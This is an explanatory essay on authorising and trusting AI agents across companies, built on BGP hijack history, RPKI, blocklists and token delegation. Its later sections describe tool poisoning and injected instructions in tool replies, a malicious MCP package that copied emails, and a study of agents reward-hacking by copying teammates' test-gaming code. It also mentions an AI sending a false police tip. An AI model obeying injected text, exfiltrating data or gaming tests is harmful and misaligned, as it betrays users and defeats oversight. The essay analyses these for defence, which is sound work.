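The furniture maker's login server (`iss`) issued this token. It lets dispatch-agent (`act`) read stock levels on behalf of employee 417 (`sub`), but only at the stock server (`aud`) and only until the expiry time (`exp`). The stock server checks the login server's signature and each of these fields. These checks don't show whether the employee wanted this lookup or whether someone's text misled the agent into making it.

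Most tokens are bearer tokens, including the one in Ghumare's sample A2A call. They work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Mistakes in the surrounding software matter too. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test of remote MCP servers with authorization in which 96.6% had a flaw in how clients registered. MCP no longer prefers that registration method.

A company may also run hundreds of copies of an agent, each for only a few minutes, and a secret stored in every copy would be easy to leak. With workload identity, the platform that starts a program checks the program's identity and gives it a short-lived credential. The IETF's WIMSE group works on this. The stock server can use such a credential to confirm that a genuine copy of dispatch-agent is calling, but it needs something like the token above to identify whom the agent is acting for.

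### Where the principal gets lost

The furniture maker's order can pass through several agents before anyone reserves a lorry. If each agent uses only its own credential for the next call, the recipients can verify the following:

| Message | The recipient can verify | The recipient cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker's agent to haulier's agent | That the furniture maker's agent sent it | Which employee gave the order |
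| Haulier's agent to subcontractor's agent | That the haulier's agent sent it | That the furniture maker ordered anything |
| Subcontractor's agent to lorry database | That the subcontractor's agent sent it | Either of the other firms |

Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, says that the original sender's identity is usually lost when a request takes two hops, such as an A2A request followed by an MCP call. He is a commentator describing common practice and gives no measurements. He focuses on gateways, the programs that many companies place between their agents and their MCP servers. If a gateway calls every server under its own name, the server's log shows only the gateway. An agent might then export 50,000 customer records because the gateway's account has permission to, even if the user does not.

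A gateway could forward the user's token unchanged, but MCP's specification advises against this, and the server that received the token might use it elsewhere in the user's name. The gateway could instead add a line that names the user, but the server would need a way to verify it. Trent recommends token exchange, in which the gateway trades the token it received for a new one that names both the user and the agent and is valid only at the next server. The token for employee 417 has this form.

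This works most easily inside one company, where every server trusts the same login server. The Lyon subcontractor has no reason to trust a login server in Dijon. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) lists what a protocol would need to work across companies. Each recipient should be able to verify that the order traces back to whoever first authorized it and that no agent passed on more authority than it received, and to detect missing hops or loops in the chain. The document is an August 2026 draft, and no deployed agent protocol is known to meet all its requirements.

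Limiting authority at each hop is hard because an agent may need access that the previous party in the chain doesn't have. The furniture maker has no access to the subcontractor's lorry database to pass on, yet the subcontractor's agent must use the database to fill the order. Justin Richer made a related point at an IETF meeting in July 2026, observing that narrowing authority along a chain often means expanding rights within a limited scope. The subcontractor's agent needs permission from the customer to arrange this delivery and permission from its own employer to use the database. A protocol that recorded only one of these permissions would either block the booking or lose track of the customer.

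The haulier's agent will probably rewrite the order for its subcontractor, much as a mailing list changes an email, and the furniture maker's signature cannot cover the new text. The haulier's agent could attach the original signed order to its own signed instructions. The subcontractor could then compare the two, but it would see the customer's whole order. ARC, which tried to preserve evidence across email intermediaries in a similar way, was never widely adopted, and agents change messages far more than email intermediaries do.

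### Revoking a credential

If an employee leaves or somebody steals an agent's token, the furniture maker needs to withdraw the permission. The simplest protection is a short lifetime, but a chain of tokens can stretch it. Suppose each token lasts one hour:

- At 9:00 the furniture maker's agent gives the haulier's agent a token.
- At 9:59 the haulier's agent uses it to obtain a new one for the subcontractor.
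- At 10:58 the subcontractor's agent uses that one to obtain a token for the lorry database, which lasts until 11:58.

If the furniture maker cancels the order at 9:05 and nobody checks for cancellations, the last token keeps working for nearly three more hours. If a rule prevented any token from expiring later than the one it came from, they would all expire by 10:00.

Recipients could instead check with the issuer every time they receive a token. A cancellation would then take effect almost at once. But every call would need an extra request, all work would stop if the issuer's server failed, and the issuer would see each use of the token. The freight service might check with the issuer before confirming a booking and rely on expiry for price lookups.

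Reddy and colleagues also want cancellations to travel along the chain, so that every affected agent stops. At the IETF meeting, Pamela Dingle pointed out that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, particularly if the agent is no longer available. If the haulier's agent has gone offline, it cannot pass the cancellation on, and the subcontractor's agent would carry on until it heard from the issuer or its token expired. Revocation also doesn't stop a lorry that is already on the road, so the firms need a cancellation procedure for that case.

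### Who answers for an agent afterwards

The disagreement over short-lived credentials came up in Vienna on 23 July 2026, at an IETF session on whether to start a working group for agent communication. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent, and the attributions are provisional. They record Naveed Ihsanullah's objection that the plan promised audits but left identity to OAuth and WIMSE, whose credentials expire. He argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. He asked whether the group would treat a durable owner as something missing from the plan or assume that somebody else had covered it, and the minutes record no direct answer.

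Thomas Hardjono asked about assigning legal liability for agents and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. Others wanted the new group to do less. Suresh Krishnan expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is and what it may do, but Kathleen Moriarty noted that people had found OAuth a poor fit and had proposed alternatives. Stephen Farrell worried that agents would have to pass around very complicated authorization information, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely.

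Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but a complaint can arrive long after the credential expires. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took about two months to come to light. By then, an hour-long token would help trace the sender only if somebody had kept a record linking it to an operator. A token that expires in an hour can still contain an owner's identifier that stays the same for years. It is harder to decide who verifies the owner and updates the record when a company is sold or closes. A dishonest operator could also register a shell company as easily as a spammer buys a domain.

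A company can keep its own list of its agents and the people responsible for them. Public work on standards for use between companies is at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and that the initiative has supported a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST has also asked for comments on agent security, but neither document is a standard that operators could adopt.

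### The privacy cost of tracing agents to people

Identifying the owner of every agent would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Reddy and colleagues would let every agent in a chain determine who first authorized a task. The subcontractor and whoever runs the lorry database could then learn who is behind an order they would otherwise know only as a delivery to Lyon. If a private individual's agent asks about clinics or debt advice, the same rule could give a dozen companies a sensitive record under that person's name. In Vienna, Nicholas Jones suggested that when a request crosses between organisations, they pass on trust in the requester's purpose, but not necessarily the requester's identity.

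The furniture maker could give each company a different identifier for the same employee and keep the list that links these identifiers to a name. If the haulier complained about "user 8142", the furniture maker would know whom to ask, and a court could order it to disclose the name. But booking services that want to enforce a single limit across all their sites need an identifier that stays the same everywhere. For business customers, the services could share the firm's identity without the employee's. A person acting alone has no employer to keep the list, so the company that supplies the agent would probably keep it and could then see every service the person's agent uses.

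## Checking what a sender is entitled to claim

The freight service can know that a message came from the haulier in Lyon without knowing whether the furniture maker hired that haulier. Networks on the internet have the same problem with routes. Each network knows its neighbours, but most of the routes they announce lead to networks it has no dealings with.

### How a route spreads

Two operators who want to exchange routes over BGP configure their routers with each other's address and autonomous system (AS) number. Each router then announces prefixes, which are blocks of addresses, and attaches an AS path, the list of networks the announcement has crossed. A network that passes an announcement on adds its own number to the front. In 2008 one of YouTube's announcements reached the RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, in these steps:

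```
YouTube announces     36561
AS3549 passes on      3549 36561
AS3356 passes on      3356 3549 36561
```

To prevent loops, a router discards any route whose path contains its own number. If it has several routes to the same prefix, it follows its operator's policy, which usually favours routes from paying customers and then shorter paths. When prefixes overlap, the router sends each packet along the route with the most specific matching prefix, however long the path is.

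BGP alone cannot check these announcements, so it relies on what CircleID's *Pakistan hijacks YouTube* calls a transitive trust model. If a network accepts a false route from a customer and passes it on, its neighbours have little reason to doubt the route because it comes from a network they know.

### The AS 7007 leak

On 25 April 1997, a customer of the US provider MAI Network Services sent it about 23,000 routes, nearly all the internet's routes at the time. *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997) gives the company's account. MAI did not filter the routes it accepted from that customer. Its router, which used AS number 7007, then split the routes into smaller prefixes and deleted their AS paths, for reasons MAI could not explain. More than 73,000 routes now appeared to start at MAI. They were more specific than the genuine routes and had very short paths, so routers elsewhere preferred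 them.

MAI's provider, Sprint, accepted the routes and passed them on. MAI cut the connection after 15 minutes and unplugged all its equipment half an hour after that. Ten minutes later Sprint phoned to say it could still see the routes, although the router had no power. Other networks kept passing them to one another, and some remained until about seven in the evening. Some providers lost contact with nearly all the US backbone operators for up to three hours, according to the RISKS Digest (1997).

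MAI acknowledged the same day, through Freedman (1997) in *7007*, that filtering its customer's routes would have avoided the major problem. Sprint could also have stopped the leak one step later by filtering MAI's routes. The missing paths made the problem harder to trace because they hid the customer whose routes MAI had accepted.

### The YouTube outage, address by address

In February 2008 YouTube announced the prefix 208.65.152.0/22. The /22 means that the first 22 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so the prefix covers the 1,024 addresses from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. Pakistan wanted to block YouTube, whose website used three addresses beginning with 208.65.153. On 24 February Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) announced 208.65.153.0/24, a block of 256 addresses that included all three. Its provider, PCCW Global (AS3491), passed the route to the rest of the internet, where it reached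 its full spread within two minutes. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* (2008) reconstructs what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Change | Where a packet for 208.65.153.238 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 | YouTube |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24 | Pakistan, because 24 matching bits beat 22 |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/24 too | Either one, depending on policy and path length |
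| 20:18 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | YouTube, from any router that accepts the /25 |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | YouTube |

The /25 routes were the most specific, but many networks refuse prefixes that small. Of the networks that send their routes to the RIPE NCC's monitoring service, 105 had YouTube's /24 and only 21 had the /25.

PCCW was the best place for a filter. It needed only a list of the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom and its customers held, and 208.65.153.0/24 was not one of them. Pakistan Telecom could still have blocked YouTube inside Pakistan, but PCCW would not have passed the route on to other networks. A network that received routes from PCCW would have needed a list covering all of PCCW's customers and their customers.

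Strict filters can also hinder the victim of a hijack. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, noticed that only YouTube's peers, the networks that exchange traffic with it as equals, seemed to have accepted the /24 it announced at 20:07. None of its providers seemed to have accepted it, apparently because their filters allowed the usual /22 and nothing more specific.

### Customer filters and routing registries

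A provider can write its customer lists by hand, but they go out of date as customers gain and give up addresses. It is easier to have software build the filters from routing registries, which are public databases where networks record the prefixes they plan to announce. But a filter built from a false entry lets the false route through. Some registries have accepted entries from people who did not hold the addresses, and many owners never delete old entries.

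The provider also has to know who its customer is. *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), published by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes an attacker who used forged identity papers to buy a connection from a multinational provider. The attacker then announced routes under an AS number that belonged to somebody else. The provider had switched BGP on without verifying the customer's identity or domain, so the attacker could do this without any technical check failing.

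Customer filters also don't check routes that arrive from peers. If one network fails to filter its customers' routes, it can pass a false route to every network it peers with.

### Origin validation

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets address holders prove what they hold. The five regional registries that allocate addresses issue certificates to the holders, who use them to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). A ROA names a prefix, the AS that may originate it and the longest prefix that AS may announce. For each new route, a router checks the origin AS, which is the last number in the AS path, and the prefix length against the ROAs. The route is valid if a ROA authorizes that origin and length, invalid if ROAs cover the addresses but none authorizes both, and "not found" if no ROA covers them. Routers that enforce the check drop only invalid routes.

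If YouTube had signed a ROA for AS36561 and 208.65.152.0/22, with a maximum length of 22, Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have been invalid both because it had the wrong origin and because it was too specific. But the /24 that YouTube announced in response would also have been invalid, so YouTube would have had to sign a new ROA first. Some operators avoid this by allowing longer prefixes in advance, which attackers can exploit.

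An attacker used such an opening in August 2026. Softaculous, whose products include the server-management program Virtualizor, distributed its updates from addresses at the hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner (AS24940) announced 162.55.0.0/16 and had a ROA that allowed any length from /16 to /24. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, shows the route that appeared on the evening of 28 August:

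```
162.55.80.0/24     ... 6204 62390 24940
```

The route probably came from AS62390, a hosting provider called NexonHost, after either a break-in or abuse by a customer. The attacker had written Hetzner's number at the end of the path, so a router checking the route would find the right origin and a permitted prefix length and mark it valid. Origin validation compares a signed record with an unsigned path, so it can catch a network that announces someone else's addresses under its own number, but not one that copies the right number into the path.

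The attacker then obtained a genuine certificate for Softaculous's domains from the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt checks who controls a domain from several places around the world, so that a local hijack produces conflicting answers. But Hetzner was not announcing its own /24, so the false announcement had no competing /24 and spread widely enough for the attacker to answer most of the checks. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) says a malicious update reached a small number of installations. The company can't list those installations because their requests never reached its servers.

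Hetzner announced its own /24 nearly 12 hours after the attack began. The hijack resumed when Hetzner withdrew that route, and ended only after Hetzner announced it again on 30 August. Madory thinks a strict ROA would have limited the false route enough for Let's Encrypt to refuse the certificate. The attacker could still have forged a route for the whole /16, which would have passed validation. But that route would have diverted only part of the traffic, because it would have competed with the genuine /16, which had a shorter path from most places.

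### Checking the path

BGPsec makes the path itself hard to forge. Each network signs the announcement along with the number of the next network to receive it. To fake the path above, the attacker would have needed Hetzner's signature on an announcement addressed to NexonHost.

BGPsec works only if every network along the path takes part. In *Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Compton (2022) asked whether an attacker could defeat BGPsec by sending a forged path with no signatures. Few operators have deployed BGPsec, so most genuine routes are unsigned and routers have to accept unsigned paths.

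BGPsec also misses route leaks, in which a network passes a genuine route to a network that should not receive it. For example, a small firm that buys internet service from two providers might mistakenly pass one provider's routes to the other. Traffic between two large networks may then go through the firm's small connection. Every signature is still correct, because every network in the path did handle the announcement. Cloudflare's *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* describes a recent leak in which AS8048 had added its own number to many of the paths several times. Repeating the number makes a route less attractive, which suggests that the leak was a mistake rather than an attempt to capture traffic.

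Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) can catch leaks by having each network sign a list of the providers it buys service from. Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* that a normal path goes up from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers, and then goes down from provider to customer. The router starts at the origin and follows the path for as long as each network has listed the next one as a provider, then does the same from the other end. If the gap between these two stretches is wider than one peering link, the path is invalid. In the small firm's leak, the path goes down to the firm and back up again, which leaves such a gap.

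ASPA also catches many forged origins. Hetzner would not have listed NexonHost as a provider, so a network that received the route from a customer or a peer could have rejected it. But a provider can still deceive its own customers by pretending to peer with Hetzner, because ASPA does not record peers. *Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509* (Snijders, 2022) points out that the path also remains unsigned. An attacker has to put its own number at the front, but it can pretend that one of Hetzner's real providers passed it the route. If that provider has not published a list, the router cannot detect the false link.

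The table shows how each defence would do alone, if every network used it and kept accurate records.

| Incident | Customer filters | Origin validation | BGPsec | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | Stop it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| YouTube, 2008 | Stop it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Virtualizor, 2026 | Stop it | Misses it, because the ROA was loose | Stops it | Stops most of it |
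| One provider's routes leaked to another | Usually stop it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

BGPsec and ASPA would not have caught the two older incidents. MAI and Pakistan Telecom appeared in the paths under their own numbers, next to their real providers, so the paths were valid even though neither network was entitled to originate the routes. A network therefore needs to check both the origin and the path.

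### Published records and enforcement

Origin validation requires address holders to publish ROAs and other networks to drop invalid routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of the world's routes had a valid ROA, about six percentage points more than a year earlier, while 37.7% had no ROA and 2.0% were invalid. A later article, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, gives a higher figure, though it comes from a company that sells address data.

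Enforcement is harder to measure. RoVista, which Chung (2026) describes, tests about 32,000 networks by checking whether their computers can reach servers on invalid prefixes. If they can't, the network or its provider may have dropped the route, and the test doesn't show which. Other researchers measure how far invalid routes spread. Slides by Palibrk cite a 2022 finding that they spread at most half as far as other routes, and a further 24% decline since. In an interview with APNIC, Doug Madory said it would be very hard to get an invalid route to even half the internet.

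An outage in Spain is further evidence that networks enforce the check. In January 2024 a hacker logged in to Orange España's account at the RIPE NCC with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI settings, which made many of its routes invalid. Other networks dropped those routes, and customers lost service. The attack worked only because networks reject invalid routes (Kentik, 2025). This enforcement also means that anyone who gets into a registry account can take a network offline.

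ASPA is much newer. The number of networks that had published provider lists grew from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, which is still only about 0.5% of all networks (APNIC, *RPKI's 2025 year in review*, 2026). APNIC opened ASPA to its members in July 2026 (APNIC, 2026). Publishing a list has no effect until other networks' routers check it, and most router software still needs changes to do so.

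One attacker exploited both gaps in 2026. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reports that two networks announced 13 prefixes belonging to Chinese carriers in June and July. None of the 13 had a ROA, and Kentik notes that China's ROA coverage had long been close to zero. From 19 July the attacker left the origins unchanged and inserted AS402425 into the paths of genuine carriers, which origin validation could not detect. This affected 1,294 prefixes in a single day's snapshot. BGPKIT at first checked only origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July, but when it searched the paths it found that the campaign had lasted until 14 October.

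Hijacks have continued since then. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining* that someone has been diverting Bitcoin miners' traffic with false routes since 20 November 2026 and collecting the rewards for the miners' computing work.

### Claims that agents make

An agent that joins the freight service can overstate what it can do. The Lyon haulier's Agent Card might list its skill as "haulage across France", while a stranger's card lists "40 chairs from Dijon to Lyon by Friday". An agent that picks the closest match will probably choose the stranger, much as routers sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan Telecom because its /24 was more specific than YouTube's /22. Anyone can write a precise description, so software that ranks agents should not treat precision as evidence of ability.

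An agent can also claim to act for a firm. The furniture maker could publish a signed list of the keys that may place orders in its name and the most each may spend. This would work much like a ROA, and RPKI's history suggests how to design it:

- **Set tight limits.** If one agent only ever books single lorries, its key should not be able to order fifty. Hetzner's ROA allowed prefixes it was not using, and the attacker took one.
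- **Decide early what a missing record means.** Routers accept routes with no ROA because dropping them would cut off more than a third of all routes. The freight service can refuse orders from firms without a list while it still has only 20 customers.
- **Check a signature and not a name.** The attacker got past Hetzner's ROA by copying Hetzner's number into an unsigned path.

Finally, an agent can pass on wider permissions than it received. To catch this, whoever receives the request has to see the whole chain.

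### A delegation chain that can only narrow

Suppose an independent warehouse in Dijon holds the forty chairs and will release them only with the furniture maker's permission. The haulier hires a subcontractor, so there are three grants of permission between the furniture maker and the lorry at the warehouse gate.

| Grant | Signed by | Given to | Permitted actions | Chairs | Days | Further grants allowed |
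|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furniture maker | Its own agent | View stock, collect | 60 | Monday to Friday | 2 |
| 2 | Furniture maker's agent | Haulier's agent | Collect | 40 | Thursday and Friday | 1 |
| 3 | Haulier's agent | Subcontractor's agent | Collect | 40 | Thursday | 0 |

The subcontractor's agent sends the warehouse all three grants with a signed request to collect 40 chairs on Thursday. The warehouse then makes four checks.

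1. **Did the furniture maker sign grant 1, and do the chairs belong to it?** This corresponds to origin validation, with the signature that BGP's version lacks.
2. **Did the agent named in each grant sign the next one, and did the last agent sign the request?** This is path validation of the kind BGPsec performs.
3. **Was each agent allowed to pass the permission to the next?** The furniture maker might publish a list of approved hauliers and require them to list their subcontractors. This is also path validation, and it resembles ASPA.
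4. **Does each grant stay within the one before it in every column?** The closest thing in BGP is the maximum length in a ROA, but that applies only to the origin.

Suppose the haulier's agent misreads the order and writes 50 chairs in grant 3. The signatures are all genuine, so the first three checks pass, but the fourth fails because 50 is more than 40. The warehouse could refuse the request, which would expose the mistake. Or it could release the smallest number in the chain, 40, so that the wider grant has no effect. In general, if *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃ are the sets of actions each grant permits, the subcontractor may take only the actions in *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *G*₃.

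Software can make this comparison only if the grants use fields with exact meanings. A router can always work out whether a /24 lies inside a /22, but nobody can compute whether "sort out the Lyon customer" includes "collect 40 chairs". If the warehouse leaves that to a model, a cleverly worded grant may lead it to the wrong answer. According to the IETF minutes from Vienna, Ted Hardie gave a related warning that a token showing a message relates to some mission differs from one that authorizes an action. An order number on the request helps the warehouse find the paperwork, but it should not authorize the collection.

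Narrowing each grant does not limit the total collected. The haulier's agent could give two subcontractors permission to collect 40 chairs each. Both chains would pass all four checks, and the subcontractors could collect 80 chairs between them. To prevent this, the warehouse has to count every collection against the grants that the chains share. Both chains contain grant 2, so the warehouse stops after 40 chairs in total. Routes don't have this problem, because using a route does not use it up.

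The furniture maker should also be told the first time a new agent appears anywhere in a chain, and the warehouse could send that notice. Madory suggests that Hetzner could have noticed the attack in a similar way, because one of its prefixes suddenly appeared behind a little-known hosting company at nearly every monitoring point. If the warehouse checked only who signed the first grant, it would repeat BGPKIT's initial mistake.

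A chain that passes every check can still carry a harmful request, which calls for other protections.

### Competence has no registry

Origin validation works because address ownership has an authoritative record. The registries allocate each block to one holder, so the question of who may announce 162.55.0.0/16 has a single answer. Company and domain registries do something similar for firms' names. But no registry records which agents are good at arranging haulage or which intend to deliver. An agent's competence is a matter of degree, varies with the job, and can change whenever its developer updates the model.

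False claims of competence can also be honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues observe that language models often misstate their confidence and make up answers. They also argue that success on repeated attempts often matters more than the ability to succeed under given conditions.

Certification, in which an outside body examines a firm or an agent and vouches for it, is one substitute for a registry. It suits facts that change slowly and can be inspected, such as a haulier's licence or insurance. It suits agents less well, because an operator could have one version certified and then run another. The certificate would have to name the model, tools and instructions that the body examined, and lapse when any of them changed. The body's check also has to be sound. Let's Encrypt issued a genuine certificate to the Virtualizor attacker after running its test over hijacked routes.

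Test results come closer to measuring competence, but a small test is weak evidence. An agent that fails one job in 20 has a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of completing 20 test jobs without an error. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. The operator must not know which jobs are tests, or it could assign a better model or a person to them. A booking service's records of completed deliveries avoid some of these problems, since the jobs are real and there may be thousands of them. But a newcomer has no such records, and an operator could book fake deliveries with itself to improve its record.

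A bond is a deposit that the operator loses if a claim proves false. To deter lying, the bond has to exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of being caught. If a haulier saves €200 a job by falsely claiming to be insured, and customers discover one such lie in four, a haulier with an €800 bond would break even on average by lying. When lies are rarely discovered, the bond needed may be too large for an honest small haulier to afford. Bonds also work poorly for vague claims such as "reliable service", which nobody can prove false.

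For an order of forty chairs, the furniture maker could use a cheap version of each. Its agent could look up the haulier's licence in a public register and ask the booking service how many deliveries the haulier has completed. It could also withhold payment until the customer in Lyon confirms that the chairs have arrived, so the haulier has its own money at stake without posting a bond.

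## Containing harm carried by valid messages

A thief who registers haulier-billing.example can send the furniture maker a false invoice that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the thief steals the password to the haulier's real mailbox, the invoice can even come from the correct address. This is phishing, in which a sender tricks people into handing over money or secrets, and it uses only the email features that honest senders use. Spammers also send from genuine accounts, and the Morris worm travelled in ordinary packets.

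Valid messages between agents can also cause harm. The haulier's agent may have a valid key and permission to send delivery notes, but a note can still contain text that leads the furniture maker's agent to do something harmful. Internet operators dealt with such harm mostly outside the protocols, by warning one another, refusing traffic from known offenders and occasionally cutting off a whole network.

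### Incident teams and shared blocklists

When the worm struck in 1988, sites duplicated one another's work and came up with conflicting solutions, according to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The CERT Coordination Center opened within weeks to coordinate responses to such incidents. Other teams followed, but differences in language, time zone and working practices hindered their cooperation. After another worm in October 1989 exposed the problem, the teams formed FIRST in 1990. SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that FIRST now has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries.

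Incident teams mostly exchange warnings between people, but a shared blocklist lets mail servers act on a warning automatically. For example, when a server receives a connection from 203.0.113.9, it reverses the order of the address's four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain and looks up 9.113.0.203.dnsbl.example in DNS. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means that the address is on the list. The server's administrator decides whether to reject the message or treat the listing as one sign of spam among several.

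The first public blocklist of this kind appeared in 1997. Spammers reacted by relaying mail through other people's poorly secured servers, so volunteers and companies created new lists to cover those servers. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports more than 700 lists. Some operators closed a list by adding every address on the internet to it, which could make any mail server still using the list reject all incoming mail.

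### Disconnecting McColo

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Some customers used those servers to control six major botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals operate remotely. The infected computers sent spam from their own addresses, so blocking McColo's addresses did little to stop it. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, complains in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had warned about McColo for years.

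On 11 November 2008, McColo's two internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Hurricane Electric's marketing director said the company acted within the hour, according to Dark Reading's *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*.

Spam fell at once. Krebs (2008) reported in *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* that the security firm IronPort measured a drop of about 66%. Google put the drop at 70% and Spamhaus at about 60%, but other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from organisations that counted spam only after a blocklist had removed most of it.

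Measurements at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support that explanation. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found that the provider's blocklist rejections fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. Rejections of mail to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000. The botnets had been sending much of the spam that was easiest to catch, so people whose provider already caught it noticed less improvement.

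The improvement lasted about four months. Spam began to rise after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). In late January, Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, reported that spam had risen 156% since November. If Google counted from the low point, spam was at about 77% of its earlier level (0.30 × 2.56). It returned to that earlier level in the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

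McColo itself briefly came back much sooner, on 15 November, when it bought a connection through a reseller of Telia, a European network. Its botnets sent spam again for a few hours until Telia cancelled the connection. Google suspected that spammers later built sturdier botnets that sent less spam to avoid exposing another host. Disconnecting McColo worked well because so much spam depended on one company, but criminals could remove that dependence.

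### What a wrongly blocked sender can do

McColo's providers decided themselves to disconnect it. A post on the NANOG mailing list for network operators argued that the providers were within their rights if they believed McColo had broken its contracts. A company disconnected this way can sue its provider or look for another one. Any honest customers of McColo would also have lost their connection, and they would have had no contract with the providers that cut it.

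A sender on a blocklist usually has no contract with the list's operator either. Some lists cover a whole range of addresses because of a few abusers, so a firm's email can be blocked because of its neighbours' abuse. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to publish their criteria, keep an audit trail and let listings expire. Operators should answer removal requests within two days, must answer within seven, and must not charge for removal, as some operators had. Where a list would quickly detect renewed abuse, Lewis and Sergeant favour removing any address on request, with no questions asked. Operators can ignore these guidelines, but they risk losing users.

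Courts have offered little help. An email marketing company, e360 Insight, sued Spamhaus over its listing and won $11.7 million by default. An appeal court threw out that award and later cut its replacement from $27,002 to $3, according to Justia's summary of *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). A better-prepared claimant might do better, because e360 had claimed lost revenue instead of lost profit. But e360 had gone out of business by the time of the later ruling, and few small firms could wait that long.

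### How text can redirect an agent

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions and tool replies together as text. Developers train models to give these sources different weight, but a model may still treat a sentence from a stranger as an instruction. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put such a sentence in a tool's description.

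Suppose the furniture maker connects its agent to a route-planning tool, and the tool's description contains an instruction to include the customer list in the "notes" field of every request. The agent might comply. The description is valid text, the request has the right format and the access token is genuine, so no check in MCP fails. A malicious description can also affect how the agent uses other tools, because the model reads it before choosing which tool to call.

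A reply can do the same. The stock server might return a supplier's comment containing an instruction to cancel an order. The server's operator may be honest, and the attacker needs only a way to get text into the database.

The client can store a fingerprint of the description that a person approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. This doesn't help with replies, which are different every time. A stronger protection is to limit what an agent can do after it reads text from outsiders. The furniture maker could have one agent read delivery notes and give a second agent, which can make bookings, only the order number, date and weight, each in a fixed format. An attacker could still falsify the date, but could not pass an instruction to the second agent.

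### The Postmark impostor

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of software packages. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own MCP server there. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the developer copied Postmark's genuine code and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server.

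The tool's fifteen clean versions spanned only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, although Koi Security describes developers who relied on the tool every day. Anyone who judges a tool by its record should count time and completed work rather than versions, because a developer can release versions as fast as they like.

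Checking the publisher's identity would have exposed this impostor, but it would not have helped if Postmark's own developer, or someone who had stolen that developer's account, had added the line. A firewall that let the program contact only Postmark would probably have failed too, because the hidden recipient was part of an otherwise normal request to send an email. The agent asked for an email to one customer and received confirmation that it had been sent. The user could have caught the theft by comparing the recipients the agent requested with those in Postmark's records.

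The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* puts the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. The developer deleted the package from npm, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, but installed copies remained, so users had to uninstall it themselves and replace any credentials it had handled. On 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The entry gives the package's name and first bad version, so other software can search for it automatically, much as a mail server consults a blocklist.

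### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also mislead one another without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code in this record "accepted" if it passed every visible test. The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

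| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
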